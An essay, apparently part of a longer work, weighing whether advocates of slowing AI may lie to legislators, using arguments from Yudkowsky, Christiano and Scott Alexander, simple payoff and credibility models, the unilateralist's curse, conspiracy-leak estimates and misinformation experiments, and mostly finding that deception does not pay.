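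The imaginary creatures show that the argument counts against an act only if people tend to overrate acts of that kind. A false forecast could bring the advocate attention, donations and invitations to testify again, so she has good reason to distrust her own enthusiasm for it. An engineer might lie to her employer to get evidence of a danger to a regulator, expecting to lose her career over it. She has less to gain and so less reason to distrust her motives in this way, though she could still be wrong out of anger or ignorance. Phil Goetz complained in a comment on the essay that Yudkowsky blamed human fallibility for everything and neglected the unpredictability of outcomes. His point strengthens the rule in politics, since even an unbiased advocate couldn't foresee how a committee, the press and rival companies would respond to her lie.

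Yudkowsky is more confident than his evidence warrants. He alludes to historical statistics on how such reasoning has turned out but gives none, and his evolutionary story is plausible but untested. Another commenter asked why the limits he sets himself should match the morals and laws of his own society so exactly. A bias toward power explains a rule against coups better than a rule against all lies. But it is relevant to the false forecast, because the advocate would be taking a decision away from legislators and making it herself.

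### The cost of being someone who would lie

Even an advocate with perfect judgement would face a problem that the argument from bias leaves out. People decide whether to believe her partly by predicting what she would do, so being the kind of person who would lie can make them distrust her before she has told a lie. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, describes a decision rule based on this in *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016). He chooses the action whose consequences he likes best, while pretending that choosing an action makes everyone know he is the kind of person who chooses it.

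Suppose a friend has told Christiano a secret, and sharing it would do some good. His rule requires him to consider what would have happened if the friend had known beforehand that he would share it. Often the friend would not have told him, and the loss from never hearing the secret usually outweighs the good that sharing it would do. This reasoning treats his choice as if it could affect whether the friend told him, which has already happened. Christiano defends it by pointing to what shapes people's expectations, such as their past dealings with him and with people like him, his reputation, and their attempts to work out how he thinks. He believes that all of these respond to what he is really like, so pretending that everyone knows what he will do gives roughly the right answer.

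Christiano argues that a low chance of discovery helps a liar less than it seems to. If people reacted equally to every lie they caught, a lie with a 5 per cent chance of discovery would carry a tenth of the expected penalty of one with a 50 per cent chance. But he expects people to react about ten times as strongly to the lie that was harder to catch, because deterring it takes a bigger penalty and because people think that cheating when nobody is likely to notice reveals more about someone's character. The stronger reaction would roughly cancel out the lower chance of discovery. He gives no data for the factor of ten, and a critic in the comments on *Integrity for consequentialists* doubted that people's anger depends on the odds of detection at all.

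If legislators knew that the advocate would misstate her forecast whenever she thought the danger great enough, they would ignore any date she gave, including dates she believed. Her lie can therefore succeed only if they think she is more honest than she is. Exposure would also hurt others who warn about AI, and Christiano counts this harm because he includes the effect on what people think of anyone similar to the liar.

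Christiano's rule doesn't forbid all lying. A householder who hides a friend from a murderer loses nothing if every murderer knows that householders lie in such cases. Christiano says he would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would give the answer away. A commenter suggested that he could also decline some harmless questions, so that a refusal would reveal nothing. The advocate could do the same by never giving dates.

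A critic objected that a consequentialist should care about what will actually happen, not what would happen if everyone could see his character. If a lie really will stay secret, the harm from everyone knowing about it is imaginary. Christiano thinks real situations seldom come close to perfect secrecy, and that plain honesty is much easier to practise than calculating when to cheat. Six years later he still broadly endorsed the rule, but no longer thought consequences fully justified it. He suspected that his earlier attempts to derive common morality from consequences had involved "some motivated cognition and philosophical error".

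### Breaking a rule that others already break

Reputation gives an advocate less reason to be honest if her opponents lie and prosper. In *What Deontological Bars?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander (not the Alexander who wrote about thresholds) tries to work out what someone in that position is allowed to do. He begins with people who try to improve the world without crossing any deontological bar, such as the one against assassinating elected leaders, even bad ones whose policies may kill thousands.

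He gives two explanations for it. The first is that the assassin may be wrong about the results. The second applies even if the assassin is a brilliant forecaster who correctly sees that a better ruler will follow. Far more people believe they are brilliant forecasters than are, and the only stable arrangement is for all of them to refuse, including the few who are right. This goes further than Yudkowsky's argument, since it restrains even people whose judgement is good.

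Scott Alexander then looks for a general principle. A common one is to act as if your maxim would become a general law. This explains the ban on assassination, but it also implies that Ukraine should abolish its army, because there would be no wars if every country did so. It would be disastrous for Ukraine to do this alone.

Scott Alexander next proposes that nobody should be the first to break a norm that generally works. Under this rule, Ukraine may keep its army because other countries have armies, but an assassin in a peaceful democracy may not shoot. However, people eager to break a norm will always find some sign that it has stopped working. Alexander says the recent attempts on Donald Trump's life don't entitle Republicans to assassinate anyone, but he can offer only common sense against someone who disagrees.

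This principle also fails when applied to lying. He asks whether he may spread misinformation on his blog for a good purpose, for instance by exaggerating an effective charity's benefits and playing down its faults. Clearly no working norm prevents mild misinformation online, so he wouldn't be the first to break one, but he still thinks a good theory should forbid it.

The version Scott Alexander settles on forbids anything that would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so that "you'd be playing cooperate while your enemy plays defect". The terms come from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, though both would do better if neither did. Ukraine may keep its army, because if it gave it up, its enemies would keep theirs and defeat it. But Alexander may not mislead his readers, because bloggers who spread misinformation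 aren't betraying him in particular, and he isn't doomed to lose if he stays honest.

He sees a gap in this reasoning. If less honest bloggers took 10 per cent of his subscriptions, or 10 per cent of the votes for his political causes, he thinks the loss would be too small to justify lying. But he doesn't know what number would be large enough, or whether he really believes any number would be. Threshold deontologists have the same trouble saying how many lives must be at stake to suspend a rule. The gap matters more to an advocate of slowing AI than to a blogger, because losing 10 per cent of the votes can defeat a bill, and she thinks that defeat could be fatal.

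The disarmament example also differs from the advocate's case in who gets hurt. Ukraine's army fights the invader, whereas the advocate would deceive a committee that is more like a neutral neighbour. The committee hasn't lied to her, though the lobbyists she wants to beat may have, and its legislators still rely on honest testimony even if the lobbyists have abandoned it.

Scott Alexander was mainly interested in a dispute between people who want to work with the least irresponsible AI companies and people who want to pause or ban AI research. Each side worries that the other is violating a deontological bar. A campaign for a pause needs mass support, which could mean allying with politicians as different as Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, training influencers to make short videos, and chanting "vapid slogans" outside company offices. Critics fear that it would also attract violent people.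 Any norm against mass politics has clearly broken down, so under his principle the campaign is allowed. But the principle also seems to allow a campaign as dishonest as the worst existing ones, which he thinks would be bad.

He suggests that a movement may have to be no worse than average, or no worse than its direct opponents, and he concludes that neither side currently falls short of its standard. Both standards could decline over time. If each movement only has to match its opponents, and each overestimates how much the other lies, both will become steadily less honest.

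When Scott Alexander considers working for an AI company, he turns to a harder comparison, a Twitter poll that asked whether people would become concentration camp guards if they could get away with being only 90 per cent as brutal as their colleagues. He notices that his principle would justify taking the job. To refuse it, he thinks, a person must act as if everyone would follow her rule while knowing that they won't, which brings back the problem of disarmament. His principle concerns fair dealing between competitors, so it leaves out what a guard owes to prisoners and what an advocate owes to the legislators she misleads.

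### What the person breaking the rule believes

A published reply, *Deontological bars should reference the actor’s beliefs*, points out that few people would object to supporting a company that used AI to help puppies. The supposed bar on supporting AI companies exists only because some of them may cause enormous harm, so on this view it should apply only to supporters who believe that harm is likely. A bar that applied regardless of belief would in effect be consequentialist. Similarly, a guest who accidentally breaks a glass hasn't violated a host's rule against destroying his things, because the rule is meant to forbid deliberate damage. By this reasoning, anyone who thinks a company's supporters are mistaken about the danger should tell them so, but not accuse them of violating a bar.

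One commenter said that rules exist to override people's conclusions about results, so a rule must still apply when the person following it thinks it gives the wrong answer. The commenter added that a rule should also coordinate people whose beliefs and values differ. Another thought that "thou shalt not kill" is strong because it is clear, and weakens once people add exceptions for intention and circumstance. The original poster replied that hardly anyone takes the commandment literally, since driving a car carries some chance of killing someone, and that people usually mean a ban on murder, which requires intent.

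A rule against lying has to consider whether the speaker believes her claim, because an advocate who sincerely but wrongly forecasts human-level AI in five years isn't lying. It doesn't have to consider whether she believes that deceiving her audience would do good. If that belief were enough to exempt her, the rule would restrain only people who had no wish to break it.

A rule that depends on what she believes about the date does give her a reason to believe whatever is convenient. She might avoid reading forecasts that could change her mind, and then say "five years" with a clear conscience. A useful rule would therefore require her to form her beliefs carefully as well as state them sincerely.

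### Whether honest people lose

Consequentialists would find it hard to defend honesty if honest people always lost to liars. In his essay *In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization* (2014), Scott Alexander argued with an activist he calls Andrew Cord, who mocked the admirers of rational debate for complaining about losing when they could copy the winners' tactics. Cord wrote that whether he used a weapon had "zero impact on whether or not those weapons are used against me". Alexander replied that, by this reasoning, someone who cared only about winning should favour assassinating prominent racists as well as lying.

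Scott Alexander then argued that restraint benefits both sides. Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland killed one another until they agreed to stop, and both were better off. Cord could object that governments enforce such agreements, while nobody enforces a ban on political lies. Alexander thinks norms can survive without an enforcer, partly because honest people seek one another out and exclude cheats, and partly because people inherit customs that even liars partly respect. For example, a Republican claimed that his Democratic opponent had voted with President Obama's economic policies 97 per cent of the time, when the figure covered votes on every subject. He misrepresented a real statistic instead of inventing one, perhaps because he feared the penalty for an outright invention.

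Cord is partly right. One advocate's honesty won't make a distant lobbying firm honest, and the truce in Northern Ireland was mutual. Scott Alexander's argument is stronger for groups whose members deal with one another repeatedly and can exclude cheats, such as AI safety researchers, or legislators and the experts they regularly consult. He also warned that if one faction may lie for its cause, another will claim the same right, and people who wanted honest discussion will leave.

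Three years later, in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), Scott Alexander added an argument about which methods favour the truth. He was responding partly to Current Affairs' *"Debate" Versus Persuasion* (2017), which defended rhetoric, though not lying, as a way to reach people whom facts don't move. Alexander called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because, under ideal conditions, it favours whoever is right, since they can present better evidence. He argued that violence and emotional appeals work equally well for anyone. A health institute can make a moving documentary about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. A side that relies on such methods should expect to win about half the time, and only "by coincidence".

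Lies can also serve any side, and they may favour the wrong one. *Asymmetric Weapons*, an explanation of the term, mentions Davis Kingsley's warning that some strategies work better for "the bad guys". Lying tends to help the side with fewer scruples, and a large campaign of lies helps the side with more money. Advocates of slowing AI are unlikely to outspend an industry that has attracted hundreds of billions of dollars. Arguing honestly also lets an advocate test her own case. If well-informed people listen fairly and keep rejecting it, she has some evidence that it is wrong, but she learns much less from their reaction to a false date.

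Debate of the kind Scott Alexander recommends is rare, though, and he admits that the ideal conditions for it may never occur. It needs two people who respect each other, want to take part and have no audience to impress, and even then it changes minds slowly. Legislative fights over AI don't happen under those conditions. He concedes that people should use symmetric weapons, since the other side will, as long as they don't mistake this for a long-term solution. An advocate who expects extinction within a few years may answer that if she loses, there will be no long term. But it doesn't follow that lying would win. She would be giving up a slow advantage for something like a coin toss against richer opponents. She could instead use slogans, stories and emotional appeals without saying anything false.

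### Which lies remain

None of these arguments rules out every lie. Yudkowsky's applies to people who can't trust their own judgement, so it seems to exempt a calm expert with a good record of predictions. But she would have to know that she was such an expert, and biased people believe that about themselves too. She also can't easily get her reasoning checked, because a lie is useful only while few people know about it, and those few will usually be her allies. If she showed the plan to her critics, as she could with an advertisement, they would warn the people she meant to deceive.

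Suppose someone considering a lie has good judgement, and a few trusted reviewers agree with her. Scott Alexander would still tell her not to lie, because less able people will claim the same exception. A strict act consequentialist can reply that her refusal won't stop them. That reply works if her decision is unconnected to anyone else's, but it is weaker in a movement whose members read the same arguments and face the same temptation. Reasoning that persuades her to lie will probably persuade others, and whoever is most optimistic about lying may then decide for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

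Philosophers can remove all these doubts by stipulating that a certain lie will definitely prevent human extinction, that nothing else will, and that nobody will ever discover it. Yudkowsky discussed the similar case of pushing one person in front of a train to save five. Someone could answer that a human can never be as certain as the example requires, but Yudkowsky called that answer a dodge. People do sometimes face such choices, and every legal system already accepts that it will jail some innocent people in order to jail the guilty. If every stipulation were true, a consequentialist would have to endorse the lie, and most other people probably would too.

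Real emergencies occasionally come close. An operator might tell an intruder that a dangerous system is already offline, to keep him from starting it. She can see the threat, her lie takes effect at once, and it deceives only the man who poses the danger. A consequentialist has little reason to keep a rule that would forbid such a lie.

The false forecast lacks those features however high the stakes are. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked what happens to his rule when one death could save an unimaginably large number of people. Another replied that such stakes make it even more important not to rely on a possibly corrupted sense that a plan will work. Higher stakes multiply the harm of a deception that backfires as well as the good of one that works, so they can't make up for poor judgement. Fear may also make her judgement worse.

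An advocate may one day be right that lying to a committee would save everyone, yet follow the rule and fail to prevent the disaster. Consequentialists who keep the rule accept that possibility because they expect people who feel sure they are in that position to be wrong far more often than right. Neither Yudkowsky nor Scott Alexander measures how often such people are wrong, so a confident advocate can still dispute that expectation.

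## What simple models say about payoff, credibility and exposure

An advocate who trusts her own judgement still has to estimate how likely her lie is to work, how likely someone is to expose it, and what would happen if they did. With a simple model, she has to put numbers on those beliefs and can see which numbers matter most. Any figure below without a named source illustrates the reasoning and is not an estimate of the real chances.

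### When a lie pays

Suppose an advocate wants governments to sign a treaty that would slow AI, and open advocacy gives her a 10 per cent chance of getting it. A lie would raise the chance to 12 per cent if it stayed hidden, but if it were exposed, the scandal would cut the chance to 5 per cent.

If the risk of exposure is 20 per cent, the lie gives the treaty a 10.6 per cent chance (0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 5), which is slightly better than honesty. If the risk is 50 per cent, the chance falls to 8.5 per cent, which is worse. The lie improves on honesty only when the risk is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

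This threshold is the gain from a hidden lie divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from an exposed one, which here is 2 / (2 + 5). If all that matters is getting the treaty, the number of lives at stake doesn't affect the threshold.

| Case | Open advocacy | Hidden lie | Exposed lie | Highest risk of exposure at which lying pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 12% | 5% | 29% |
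| The lie helps less | 10% | 11% | 5% | 17% |
| The scandal does less damage | 10% | 12% | 8% | 50% |
| Honesty is nearly hopeless, and the lie still adds two points | 1% | 3% | 0.5% | 80% |
| Honesty is nearly hopeless, and the lie adds a fifth | 1% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 29% |

Small errors in the estimates change the threshold a lot. If the hidden lie would give the treaty an 11 per cent chance, the advocate should accept at most a 17 per cent risk of exposure, and nobody can forecast international politics to within one percentage point. She also has to compare the lie with the best honest campaign she could run. If putting the same effort into open advocacy would have raised the treaty's chance from 10 to 11 per cent, the threshold falls to 14 per cent.

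The case for lying looks much stronger when open advocacy has almost no chance. If it has a 1 per cent chance and the lie still adds two points, lying improves her odds at any risk of exposure below 80 per cent. If honesty has no chance, she has nothing to lose and should lie unless exposure is certain. Someone who thinks honest campaigning has failed would reason this way.

But the result depends on the lie working about as well in a hopeless situation as in a hopeful one. Whatever makes honest advocacy hopeless, such as a rich industry lobby or distrust between governments, would probably obstruct a dishonest campaign too. In the original example, the lie raised the treaty's chances by a fifth and exposure halved them. If the same proportions hold when open advocacy has a 1 per cent chance, the threshold is again 29 per cent. Desperation strengthens the case for lying only if she has some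 reason to think a lie would overcome obstacles that honest advocacy can't.

The model also assumes only one attempt at a treaty. Suppose instead that governments that reject the first treaty will consider another a few years later. Each attempt has a 10 per cent chance under open advocacy, but a scandal would hold the chance at 5 per cent both times. Honesty then gives a 19 per cent chance of getting at least one treaty. A lie on the first attempt gives about 21 per cent if it stays hidden and about 10 per cent if someone exposes it, so lying improves the odds only if the risk of exposure is below about 16 per cent. The longer a scandal lasts and the more chances remain, the less risk an advocate should take. If she believes this is the last chance, she can ignore the harm to later attempts, so her forecast of when dangerous AI will arrive affects whether she should lie as well as how urgently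 she should act.

### What suspicion does to a warning

Part of the damage from a scandal comes from how listeners interpret later warnings. Suppose an honest expert examines AI systems and reports to legislators. She gives a warning 90 per cent of the time when a system is dangerous and 10 per cent of the time when it is not. Before hearing from her, the legislators think there is a 10 per cent chance that a particular system is dangerous.

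In 1,000 such cases, 100 systems would be dangerous and she would warn about 90 of them. She would also raise 90 false alarms about the 900 safe ones. Half of her 180 warnings would be correct, so a warning from her should raise the legislators' estimate from 10 to 50 per cent.

Now suppose the legislators think there is an even chance that she would warn them whatever she found. They should then expect 95 warnings about the 100 dangerous systems and 495 about the 900 safe ones. Only 95 of those 590 warnings would be correct, so the same warning raises their estimate to 16 per cent. Even if she is honest and has strong evidence, they have less reason to act on her warning.

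Even mild suspicion makes her warnings less persuasive. If the legislators think there is a 10 per cent chance that she would warn them regardless, her warning lifts their estimate to only 35 per cent instead of 50. An honest expert's warnings are valuable because she rarely gives false alarms, and a few automatic warnings can outnumber those false alarms. If she says a system is safe, however, they can believe her as much as before, because someone who always warns would never say that.

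Deception harms honest allies whenever listeners can't tell them apart from the liar. Christiano's rule for consequentialists counts this harm, and the model shows how large it could be. If two honest experts reach their conclusions independently and both warn, the legislators' estimate should rise from 10 to 90 per cent. But if the legislators think it just as likely that both experts belong to a movement whose members always warn, the two warnings raise the estimate to only about 17 per cent, barely more than one warning would. A movement suspected of deception can't make up for its lost credibility by finding more people to say the same thing.

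These results assume that the legislators follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in response to evidence. Real audiences are less consistent, so experiments are a better guide to how much exposure affects trust. The model also assumes that the legislators have only the expert's word. If she can show them a test that her critics can repeat, her character matters much less. An honest expert under suspicion can therefore recover some influence by making her claims easier to check, which a liar has to avoid.

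An advocate might reply that she has little credibility left to lose, because her opponents already call everyone who warns about AI a liar. If legislators already think there is an even chance that she would warn regardless, raising that chance to 60 per cent reduces the effect of her warning only from 16 to 14 per cent. But her deception would also damage the credibility of other people who share her cause, and they may still have plenty.

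### The most optimistic person decides

Any member of a movement could start a covert campaign without asking the others. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates what happens when each of several well-meaning people can act for everyone. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin released a few rabbits in Australia because he thought they would do little harm and provide some hunting. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't, but one person was enough, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

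In their model, *N* people each estimate the value of an act, and each person's estimate is the true value, *V*, plus a random error. Anyone who thinks the value is positive goes ahead. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, which gives the probability that an error is no larger than a certain size, the chance that at least one person goes ahead is:

1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the act is harmful, with a true value one standard error below zero, so a typical mistake in judging it is about as large as the harm. One person has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that at least one person does so is 58 per cent in a group of five and 82 per cent in a group of ten.

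Everyone in the model is unselfish and unbiased, so their errors are as likely to make the act look too bad as too good. But the errors of cautious people have no effect, because they do nothing. This problem differs from the self-serving judgement that Yudkowsky warned about, and a movement could suffer from both. The same arithmetic helps when an act is good, because someone will almost certainly see its value even if several others are too pessimistic.

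The numbers depend on people making independent errors. Members of the AI safety community read many of the same essays, so they probably make similar mistakes. If all ten people made exactly the same error, the chance that at least one would go ahead would fall from 82 per cent to 16 per cent, the same as for one person. Their agreement would also be very weak evidence that they were right, because ten identical judgments would provide no more information than one.

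Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone, which they call the principle of conformity. One way is to share evidence and reasoning beforehand, in the hope of agreeing. Another is for each person to discount her own estimate. Before acting, she should imagine that everyone else has considered the question and decided not to act, because that is when her decision makes a difference. If good and bad acts are about equally common, typical errors are as large as the typical stakes, and everyone uses the same rule, an act should look good by about half a standard error before either of two people takes it. With four people, the threshold rises to a full standard error.

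People can also keep their own opinions but let a group decide what to do. They might obey existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or, when they can't communicate, act only if they think a majority would approve. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, although the paper doesn't recommend it.

Secrecy makes several of these remedies harder to use, because an advocate can't safely show a planned deception to her critics. She can still discount her own estimate. She can also imagine a vote, but then she has to decide who would get one. The paper raises the possibility of including everyone the act would affect, which in the case of a lie includes the people she means to deceive.

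Bostrom and colleagues raise the strongest objection themselves, which is that much historical progress began with people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that earlier societies may have been too obedient for other reasons. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses their concession about history to defend unilateral action.

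It also suggests that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included outsiders. That defence works for a leak because the public may well want to know what its government is hiding, but the public is much less likely to vote to let someone deceive it.

The model applies to AI developers too. If ten companies could each build a dangerous system, and nine decided against it, the most optimistic one would still impose the risk on everyone. This is a good reason for binding rules on AI development. But the people who want those rules face the same problem when they choose their tactics.

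### How long a secret lasts

The payoff model needs a figure for the risk of exposure, and the best-known attempt to calculate one comes from research on conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that huge plots, such as a faked moon landing, would have come to light long ago. He assumed that any leak by a participant exposes the plot, and that each participant has the same small chance of leaking each year. If *N* people keep a secret for *t* years and each has a yearly leak probability of *p*, the chance that it comes out is:

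L = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

The inner part, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is the chance that at least one of the *N* people leaks in a given year. The formula uses this chance as a constant yearly failure rate and adds up the risk over time.

Grimes estimated *p* from three real secrets: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50 per cent chance of coming out by the time it did. The resulting leak rates ranged from 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ per person per year (about four in a million) for PRISM to 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ (about one in 4,000) for the FBI case.

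If 20 people know about a covert campaign and need to hide it for ten years, the chance of exposure is 0.08 per cent at the lowest leak rate and 4.8 per cent at the highest. Both are far below the 29 per cent at which the illustrative lie stops being worthwhile. At the highest rate, about 140 people could know the secret for ten years before the risk reached 29 per cent.

The model therefore predicts a lower risk of exposure for small secret groups, although Grimes built it to discredit stories about enormous ones. He thought conspiracies stay secret mainly because few people know about them, and calculated that even with the lowest leak rate, no more than 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with a risk of exposure below 5 per cent. An advocate who took the formula at face value could conclude that a few discreet friends run almost no risk of exposure.

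The leak rates depend heavily on whom Grimes counted. For PRISM he used the agency's entire staff of 30,000, though he acknowledged that far fewer people probably knew about the programme. For the FBI case he used an estimated 500 forensic staff, because the scandal extended beyond the 28 analysts who worked on hair evidence. He deliberately chose high numbers to make conspirators look good at keeping secrets. That was a cautious choice when he was arguing that big conspiracies fail, but someone planning a small one shouldn't rely on the resulting rates, because they are likely to understate her risk of exposure.

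If those 28 analysts were the only people who could have exposed the FBI's secret, the same method would give a leak rate of about one in 230 per person per year, and the 20-person campaign would have a 57 per cent chance of exposure over ten years. The estimated risk for the same group is 0.08, 4.8 or 57 per cent, depending on which historical case one uses and how many people one thinks knew about it, so the advocate can't use the formula to work out whether her lie would be worth the risk.

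Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, criticises several parts of the model, including its counting of whole institutions. All three of Grimes's cases are secrets that came out. Nobody can count the ones that didn't, so the sample may make secrets look harder to keep than they are. Grimes also dated the Tuskegee conspiracy from 1947, when he considered that withholding penicillin had made the study unethical, instead of 1932, when officials began deceiving the men. By Grimes's own figure the conspiracy involved 6,700 people, and counted from 1932 it lasted 40 years. However, the study's doctors published their findings in medical journals throughout, so it was mainly a secret from the patients.

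A leak doesn't always expose a secret. According to Hagen, an AT&T technician and two NSA employees had disclosed information about the agency's surveillance before Edward Snowden did, with little effect. Snowden had documents to prove what he said. People might likewise dismiss a former colleague's accusations against a covert campaigner, but the AI industry would have the money and the motive to investigate and publicise them.

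Hagen also discusses an objection by the philosopher M Dentith that the whistleblowers in Grimes's cases weren't conspirators. They worked for the same institutions and discovered what others were doing. The people who could expose a campaign group's deception therefore include the accountant who pays the invoices and the new employee who reads old messages, as well as the planners. Even an advocate who lies about her forecast without accomplices could be exposed by anyone who has heard her real opinion.

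The fixed leak rate leaves out people's reasons for talking. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* describes the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that a conspiracy is "defectible" when its members would lose little and gain a lot by betraying it. A spy may go to prison for talking, while a member of a campaign group who revealed its lies might lose some friends but gain public praise, a clear conscience and perhaps a job. People who joined because they cared about the fate of humanity may also be unusually willing to confess if they come to think the deception was wrong.

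The mathematics had a separate problem, which nmrqip (2016) pointed out on the journal's website in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. The original formula failed when the number of conspirators changed over time. As conspirators died, its curves showed a falling chance that the secret had already come out, which is impossible. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed this and noted that the version for a group of constant size, used above, was unaffected. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, later restated that version in the same form.

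The correction didn't satisfy everyone. In the discussion that nmrqip started, Martin Robbins objected that nobody could get a general leak rate from three cases when one had a rate more than 50 times those of the other two. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. That is a fair defence of Grimes's argument, but the lowest estimate is again the wrong one for a cautious conspirator.

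Grimes counts only leaks from insiders, which is the model's largest omission when it is applied to political deception. Journalists trace money, social media companies look for fake accounts, and opponents check suspicious claims. A false story that reaches millions of people gives them plenty to examine, even if only a few people invented it. At best, then, the formula estimates the risk of exposure if nobody outside the group were looking.

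The philosopher David Coady, whose argument Hagen develops, points out that many conspiracies need to stay secret only until they have achieved their purpose. An advocate might need her lie to survive only until a legislature votes. But a treaty to slow AI would have to last for years, and governments that discovered they had been deceived into signing it could withdraw. For a treaty, the formula should therefore use the whole time the treaty has to hold.

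### What stopping one firm achieves

In the models so far, a successful tactic is assumed to slow AI. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, argues that many successful tactics would not slow it. He was writing about unlawful violence, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, but much of his reasoning concerns how the AI industry works.

A superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, could kill people on the other side of the world, so stopping its development in one place protects nobody if it continues somewhere else. Yudkowsky thinks it would continue. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut his laboratory down, Google would replace him. If Google stopped its AI research, its researchers would join other companies. Those companies would also buy the chips Google no longer needed, because Nvidia, the main supplier,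 can't meet demand. If any one researcher quit, someone else would make similar discoveries a few months later.

He contrasts this with campaigns in which partial success counts. Preventing one coal-fired power station keeps some carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere even if others are built. Shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would only make everyone die slightly later, rather than save 5 per cent of the people whom superintelligent AI would otherwise kill. The delay would be less than 5 per cent because research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of people doing it.

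This replaceability argument applies to infiltration and blackmail-style pressure against a single company. Suppose one company would build a dangerous system in 48 months and its closest rival in 51. Stopping the leader completely, by any means, delays such a system by at most three months. The delay is shorter if the leader's staff and chips go to the rival, and stopping the leader could increase the danger if the rival is less careful. The result depends on the size of the lead, so stopping the leader would achieve a great deal if its closest rival were five years behind.

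Replaceability also weakens the case for spreading a cancer story to block a data centre, because the company can build elsewhere. Yudkowsky says he similarly told the people behind a proposed national ban on new data centres that a system in another country could be just as deadly. They later added limits on exporting chips to countries without similar rules, and he thinks his comments may have contributed. Open argument may have improved the proposal in this case, though this is one anecdote from an interested party.

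One commenter on the essay objected that it undervalues local efforts. If closing one laboratory delayed AI development by a few months, governments could use the time to pass laws and researchers could use it to make AI safer. Small delays might add up, and one region's restrictions might encourage others. Another commenter replied that some local efforts help build a coalition for global action, while others, such as political violence, make that harder.

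A calculation shows why both readers could be right. Suppose dangerous AI will arrive in four years, and governments have a 10 per cent chance of agreeing an effective treaty in each year until then. The chance that they agree in time is 34 per cent. A delay of three months raises it to 36 per cent, a small gain that matters a great deal when everyone's life is at stake. But if the tactic that caused the delay also made governments warier of the campaign to slow AI, and cut the yearly chance from 10 to 9 per cent, the chance of a treaty in time would fall to 33 per cent, lower than without the tactic.

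A longer delay can justify more damage. If the tactic delayed development by a full year, it would be worthwhile as long as the yearly chance stayed above about 8 per cent. Openly agreed delays have an advantage because they don't create a scandal. Anthropic's postponement of its next model for at least six weeks doesn't reduce trust in the cause, although it gives the world little extra time if competitors use those weeks to catch up.

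Replaceability is a much weaker objection to deception aimed at a law or a treaty. Yudkowsky wants an international agreement to keep the specialised chips used for advanced AI in a limited number of supervised data centres, and an advocate who lies to legislators could say that she is pursuing that agreement. His essay compares violence to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer, which fails however certain the diagnosis is. A lie that helps to pass a law could at least help to reduce the danger from AI.

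She still has to get governments to agree, and each has scientists and intelligence agencies that can check her claims. If five governments each had an independent 20 per cent chance of discovering her deception, the chance that at least one would discover it would be 67 per cent, more than twice the level at which the illustrative lie is no longer worth telling. A government that disliked the treaty would also have a strong reason to publish what it found. She could reduce the risk by deceiving only one country's legislators, but then she would probably get only a national law. AI development could then move abroad unless that country controlled something the others needed, such as the supply of advanced chips.

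## Experiments on misinformation, hidden sponsors and extreme tactics

Researchers have measured how far a deception moves opinion while it stays hidden and how much the deceiver loses once it is exposed. They gave people misleading messages and then revealed the truth. The experiments were about wetlands, drug prices and executive pay rather than AI, so the results apply to the advocate only by analogy.

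### False beliefs that survive correction

A lie can still affect what people believe after they learn that it was false. Suppose a newspaper reports that a warehouse fire began among tins of paint, then retracts the detail about the paint. Some readers who remember the retraction will still blame paint for the thick smoke. Psychologists call this the continued influence of misinformation.

Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that, on average, correction leaves a little of the false belief in place. The remaining effect was very small (a correlation of −0.05, where zero would mean that correction had removed the whole effect) and only just reached statistical significance. If we picked one person who had heard a falsehood and its correction, and another who had heard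 neither, the first would hold the more mistaken view about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

Other estimates of the remaining effect are much larger, and researchers still disagree about how well corrections work. Butler and colleagues challenged a meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracin, arguing that corrections are effective for science misinformation. Chan and Albarracin defended their analysis in December 2025 in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

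The average may understate how long the advocate's false forecast would last. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when people attribute the misinformation to a credible source, when they have heard it several times, and when the correction comes late. A respected expert who repeats her forecast at several hearings and goes unexposed for years would meet all three conditions. But corrections work better when they come from the source of the misinformation, so if she confessed once the bill had passed, her confession would correct the false belief more effectively than the same correction from someone else.

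Even a belief that outlasted its correction wouldn't stop legislators from repealing the bill.

Astroturfing also seems able to mislead people with little effort. In *The biasing effects of political astroturfing comments on public opinion perceptions*, Zerback and Töpfl tested forged online comments on political subjects, including the manipulation of the 2016 US presidential election. Only a few comments were enough to shift readers' impressions of public opinion in the direction the comments favoured.

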